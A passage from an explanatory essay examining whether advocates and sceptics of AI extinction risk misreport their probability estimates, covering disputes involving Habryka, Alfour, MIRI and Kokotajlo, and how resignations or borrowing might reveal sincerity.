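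Habryka has accused Alfour's side of overstating a different danger, that of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. He called ControlAI's past campaign against them misleading and its statistics cherry-picked, and guessed that the campaigners' real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He asked how serious Habryka thought ControlAI believed deepfakes to be, and how serious its material had made them sound. Comparing the two is the right way to judge whether ControlAI overstated the danger, but Habryka was guessing at what ControlAI believed.

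Sceptics may also overstate the risk to fit in. A commenter who doubts the idea of extinction by AI wrote that effective altruists are under strong social pressure to take it seriously, and that some who privately think it nonsense will politely call the chance worryingly high. Another sceptic in the same discussion reported feeling little of this pressure. If people misreport in both directions, one person might tell effective altruists 10% while believing 1%, and another might tell a senator 2% while believing 10%.

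### When a sincere number sounds absurd

Some people who are concerned about AI risk worry about the use of near-certain estimates of catastrophe. One of them urged Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), not to lead with its leaders' estimates, because a 99.9% chance of doom sounds crazy to most people and could discredit more moderate warnings. He thought MIRI should instead stress that experts disagree widely, which he considered reason enough not to build superintelligence. He later accepted that he had probably exaggerated MIRI's claims, and said he had not seen Yudkowsky use such a high figure for some time.

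Someone familiar with MIRI's communications, but not speaking for it, replied that it would be dishonest for MIRI to say "we're really not sure" when its leaders are sure. The critic answered that by "we" he meant humanity. MIRI could honestly say that experts as a group are divided, but if it said only that, listeners would assume that MIRI was undecided too. It can avoid this by also stating its own view, for example by saying that its leaders are nearly certain and that most experts are not.

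A speaker may also understate the risk for fear of how people would react to a higher estimate. Gold reports that the software engineer Bryan Cantrill called it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear about extinction. His complaint is about the effects of the warning, so it would apply even to an accurate one. The most serious effect would be violence. Somebody who hears that a company has a 10% chance of killing everyone might decide that attacking its staff is justified, and a speaker who foresaw this might say 2% instead.

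As a reason to misreport, the fear of provoking violence has the same weaknesses as the fear of panic. The lower number would also reach regulators who could reduce the danger lawfully. If the real estimate came out, those most inclined to violence would have new grounds to think nobody in authority could be trusted. The speaker could instead state 10% and explain why violence would be wrong and would make cooperation on safety harder.

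### Looking at what people do

Because anyone can claim to be sincere, some people look at whether advocates act on their stated beliefs. One sceptic suggested asking those who expect extinction soon whether they are borrowing money, since they would not expect to repay it in full. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said he had left student debt unpaid and bought a car on credit for this reason. Habryka replied that hardly any loans let a person profit from such a belief, because the borrower has to keep enough money to repay them. Not borrowing is therefore very little evidence that someone is insincere.

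Giving up a job is better evidence of sincerity than denying that the warnings are all marketing. Suppose half of the people who issue warnings are sincere, and sincere people are four times as likely as the others to resign in protest. Everyone would make the denial, so it leaves the chance that a particular speaker is sincere at 50%. A resignation raises that chance to 80%. Thomas wrote that he would give up his shares in Anthropic for a 1% better chance of survival, but so far he has only said so, whereas Coxon did leave.

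Even a resignation is weak evidence of a person's real estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance that their employer will help to kill everyone has ample reason to leave, and so does someone who believes the chance is 30%. To find out whether Coxon had stated his real estimate, his former colleagues would have to remember what he told them before he resigned.
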